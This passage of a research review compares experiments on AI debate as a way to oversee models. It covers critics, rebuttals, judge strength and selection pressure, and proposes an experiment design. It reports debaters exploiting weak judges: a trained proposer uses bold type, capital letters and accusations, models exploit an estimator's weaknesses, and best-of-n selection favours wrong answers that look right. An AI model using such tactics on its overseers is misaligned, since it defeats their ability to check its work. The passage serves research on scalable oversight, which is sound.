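Debate helped in three pairings and made no measurable difference in the other two. The gain in the first row depends partly on the judge's instructions. A simpler prompt improved the judge's performance without a critic, and the advantage of debate fell to 7.3 points.

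Elasky and colleagues found two differences between the pairings that benefited from debate and those that didn't. Where debate helped, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the gpt-oss pairing, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less often. In a sample of its correct verdicts, the judge had worked through the solution itself 67–82% of the time without a critic, but only 16–31% of the time with one. It tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it.

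A stronger judge also gains less from the critic. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the 35B judge in the first row with the 122B model, the gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the judge's score without a critic rose by 11 points while its score after a debate hardly changed.

Elasky and colleagues then removed all the later speeches, leaving only the solution and the critic's opening. In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge reached the same verdict as in the full debate on 94–99% of problems. The judge's accuracy can't change by more than the share of verdicts that change, so the later speeches changed it by at most 6 percentage points, and in some cases by at most 1. They concluded that a solution, one critique and a verdict provide most of the benefit of debate at a lower cost.

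The "single independent critique" is independent only in that the critic is separate from the proposer. The critic has read the solution, so the shortened debate is a sequential exchange, which corresponds to Sigma-2 and not to S2P. The programming task resembles the smaller-circuit problem, since the critic can refute a program by naming an input on which it fails. The experiment shows that little is lost by stopping after the critic's reply, but not that the critic could have written its argument without seeing the program.

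Elasky and colleagues ran something closer to a blind exchange to check whether debate wins only because it uses more computing power. Two advisers each wrote and defended their own program without seeing the other's. In the first Qwen pairing, adding the second adviser raised the judge's score from 69.5 to 71.7, which was not a significant change. With the critic's opening instead, the same judge scored 84.6. In the other Qwen pairing, the second adviser lowered the score from 69.4 to 63.8. These results suggest that a critic who reads the program before criticising it helps the judge a great deal. But the comparison is imperfect, because both advisers were defending their own work and may often have submitted equivalent programs, so the judge may not have heard any objection.

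### Choosing the best of many solutions

In 2026, Arcadia Alignment published a study in which rebuttals did help. It measured whether a proposer that tries to win ends up giving correct answers, rather than how often the judge is right. That measure is closer to the purpose of AI debate, which is to train the debaters.

Training models in every format would have been expensive, so the researchers used selection to imitate training. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, which cost about $500 per problem. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, read each transcript and gave the probability that the solution was correct. The researchers then calculated how often the solution would actually be correct if the proposer sampled up to 20 solutions and kept the one that scored best with the judge.

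When solutions to ten programming problems were selected by the judge's opinion alone, the judge rated the selected solutions more favourably but they became less accurate, because this method picked out wrong programs that looked right. Adding a critic stopped this, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. Giving the proposer the same number of extra words to think, instead of a debate, did not have the same effect.

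The rebuttal also helped on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, an earlier and easier set. But it reduced accuracy on mathematical proofs in the programming language Lean. A critic may say that a proof relies on a theorem missing from Lean's library, and the proposer may reply that the theorem is there. A judge who can't look it up has to decide which to believe.

These results all come from 28 problems chosen because Sonnet 4.6 usually failed them, although another 30 chosen at random showed similar trends. The study compares debates of one, two and three alternating statements. Debaters had already read what they were answering when they wrote a critique or rebuttal, so this study too has no blind format, in which neither side sees the other's argument before writing.

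The results may be compatible with those of Elasky and colleagues. Suppose 3% of solutions are wrong but look perfect to the judge, and a rebuttal would expose them. On randomly chosen solutions, the rebuttal would improve the judge's accuracy by only 3 points, an effect that is easy to miss. But there is a 46% chance that a set of 20 solutions contains at least one of these, and if it does, a proposer that keeps the solution the judge rates highest will often keep a wrong one. So a rebuttal that changes few verdicts on random solutions can matter much more when debaters search for the judge's mistakes.

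One of Arcadia Alignment's examples shows how easily a judge can believe a false argument. A walker moves at random around a tree with several arms, painting every point it reaches, and the problem is to find the average number of moves it needs to paint the whole tree. For two arms of length one, the proposed program gives 6, but the correct answer is 5. The first move paints one tip. Each attempt to reach the other tip takes two moves and succeeds half the time, so reaching it adds four moves on average.

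In a weak critique of this program, the critic also calculated 6 and called the match accidental. The judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. In a stronger critique, the critic calculated 4 and declared the program wrong, and the judge put the chance at zero. Arcadia Alignment describes this as a successful counterexample. The critic did choose an input on which the program fails, but 4 was also the wrong answer, and the judge evidently hadn't checked it.

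### Why replies so often changed nothing

Some of the null results could be due to chance. With 400 questions and an accuracy of about 76%, as in Khan and colleagues' experiment, a difference of less than about 6 points between two formats could be noise, unless the judge makes mostly the same mistakes in both. Elasky and colleagues calculated that they would probably have missed a gain smaller than 3 to 5 points in the two pairings where debate made no difference. So most of these studies could have missed a small benefit from rebuttal, but probably not a large one. Arnesen and colleagues had enough data to detect a 4-point gain from training, and Khan and colleagues found that extra rounds made their weaker judge worse.

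That decline suggests some judges are too weak to use replies. On questions without a hidden text, Kenton and colleagues' weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did better answering directly than reading a debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people improved on their first answers after a debate, but weaker AI judges didn't. Yet in Khan and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4-Turbo was strong enough to follow a debate and still gained nothing from extra rounds.

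*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* even found the opposite pattern. It trained debaters in three formats: an answer alone, an answer with a critique, and an answer with both a critique and a rebuttal. With a deliberately weakened judge, each additional statement made the answers more accurate. The weakened judge with a rebuttal did nearly as well as the normal judge with only a critique.

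These findings are easier to reconcile if judges can be weak in two ways. A judge who can't solve a problem alone has more to gain from the debaters' work, but one who can't follow or check an argument loses track as the debate gets longer. The judge in the theory is weak only in the first way. Even in the experiment with the weakened judge, the trained proposer filled its rebuttals with bold type, capital letters and accusations against its opponent, which suggests that the debaters were partly trying to exploit an inability to check arguments.

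The task seems to best explain the result on the reading questions. Both sides knew from the start which two answers were in dispute, so each could attack the other's answer in its opening. In the experiment with handwritten digits, forcing the liar to name its digit in advance helped the honest debater for the same reason. A short story also has only a few passages that bear on a question, and each side can quote the best one without waiting for its opponent. The judge then compares two pieces of evidence. Khan and colleagues found that judges were more accurate when they saw only the quotes than when they saw quotes and arguments together, because arguments of any kind helped the side that was wrong.

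The task may also explain why later speeches added so little to the critic's opening. If the critic names an input on which a program fails, the judge can check the claim by tracing the program on that input, so a rebuttal is useful only if the judge can't trace reliably. Arcadia Alignment's judge had to answer in one word without reasoning first, which would make it rely more on the proposer's rebuttal. But letting the judge reason first on the programming problems hardly changed the researchers' conclusions, so this can't be the whole explanation.

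*Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) reports a similar pattern when copies of a small model debated whether chatbots had given unsafe responses. Agreement with the correct labels was measured by kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.57 without debate, 0.70 after one round, 0.73 after three and 0.72 after five, so most of the gain came from the first round.

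Extra rounds may not have helped because the debaters were bad at replying. Kenton and colleagues regard their result on the number of rounds as only a mildly negative sign, because trained models might learn to use later rounds to rebut their opponent's earlier claims. They also mention an earlier experiment by Michael and colleagues in which debate helped judges when skilled people argued but not when GPT-4 did. Arnesen and colleagues trained their debaters and still saw no benefit from a second turn, but they used a small model and only two stages of self-play training.

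Training doesn't guarantee that debaters learn to use a format. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models on prover-estimator debate, in which one side estimates how likely each of the other's subclaims is to be true. The models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no useful information. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what models can learn through gradual training, and argue that small scale alone doesn't explain the failure. But their models had only about a billion parameters, and some of their estimators couldn't reliably produce a valid probability, so larger models might do better.

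In Arcadia Alignment's experiments, the benefit came from having a critic and a rebuttal at all. Choosing the most effective critiques and rebuttals gave no significant improvement over using ordinary ones, which points to a different limit on what training might add. The researchers suggest that the proposer may not yet have been under enough pressure to find arguments that beat an ordinary critic.

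### An experiment that would isolate the reply

None of these studies compares arguments written blind, arguments written in sequence and debates of several rounds with the same task, the same judge and the same number of words. Without a fixed word limit, a longer debate gives the judge more evidence as well as more replies. An experiment might allow each side 300 words:

| Format | What a debater has read before writing | Words per side |
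|---|---|---|
| Single simultaneous exchange | The question | One argument of 300 |
| Sequential exchange, yes-side first | The no-side has also read the yes-side's argument | One argument of 300 |
| Sequential exchange, no-side first | The yes-side has also read the no-side's argument | One argument of 300 |
| Three simultaneous rounds | Everything from earlier rounds | Three arguments of 100 |
| Three blind instalments | The question and its own earlier arguments | Three arguments of 100 |

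The last format would show whether any gain from three rounds comes from reading the opponent's arguments or just from dividing an argument into parts. Each format would need debaters trained for it, as in Arnesen and colleagues' one-turn experiment, because a debater trained to reply later may hold back its best evidence.

The order in which the judge reads the arguments should be randomized independently of the order in which the debaters wrote them. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), human judges were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and only 41% when it spoke second. An effect that large could hide any advantage of having the last word.

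The choice of questions matters most. Multiple-choice questions tell both sides what they have to attack, so the yes-side should instead be free to submit its own solution, such as a program. The no-side would submit inputs on which the program might fail, and the judge would have a tool to run it on those inputs. This would keep the judge's mistakes in tracing code from obscuring the effect of the format. The theory then makes different predictions for three kinds of problem:

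- If a short list of inputs catches nearly every wrong program, a blind exchange should do as well as a sequential one.
- If each wrong program fails on different inputs, too many to list in 300 words, the sequential exchange with the yes-side first should do better.
- If the dispute is about the result of a long computation and the judge can check only a few steps, debates of several rounds should beat both.

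Researchers would also need to be sure which answers are correct. Elasky and colleagues examined BigCodeBench, a popular set of 1,140 programming tasks, and an automated review found at least one flaw in 57% of them. In one task, the instructions counted both the start and end dates of a period, which makes ten days from 1 to 10 January, but the test required nine. A critic can truthfully say that a program that follows the instructions will fail such a test. Longer debates give the critic more chances to find these errors, and researchers would then mistake the effects of a flawed benchmark for effects of the debate format.

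If two formats lead to different verdicts on 10% of questions, an experiment would need about 860 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference in accuracy. If the verdicts differ on 20%, it would need about 1,700. The researchers should measure accuracy both on ordinary arguments and on arguments selected because they persuaded the judge, since training would favour such arguments.
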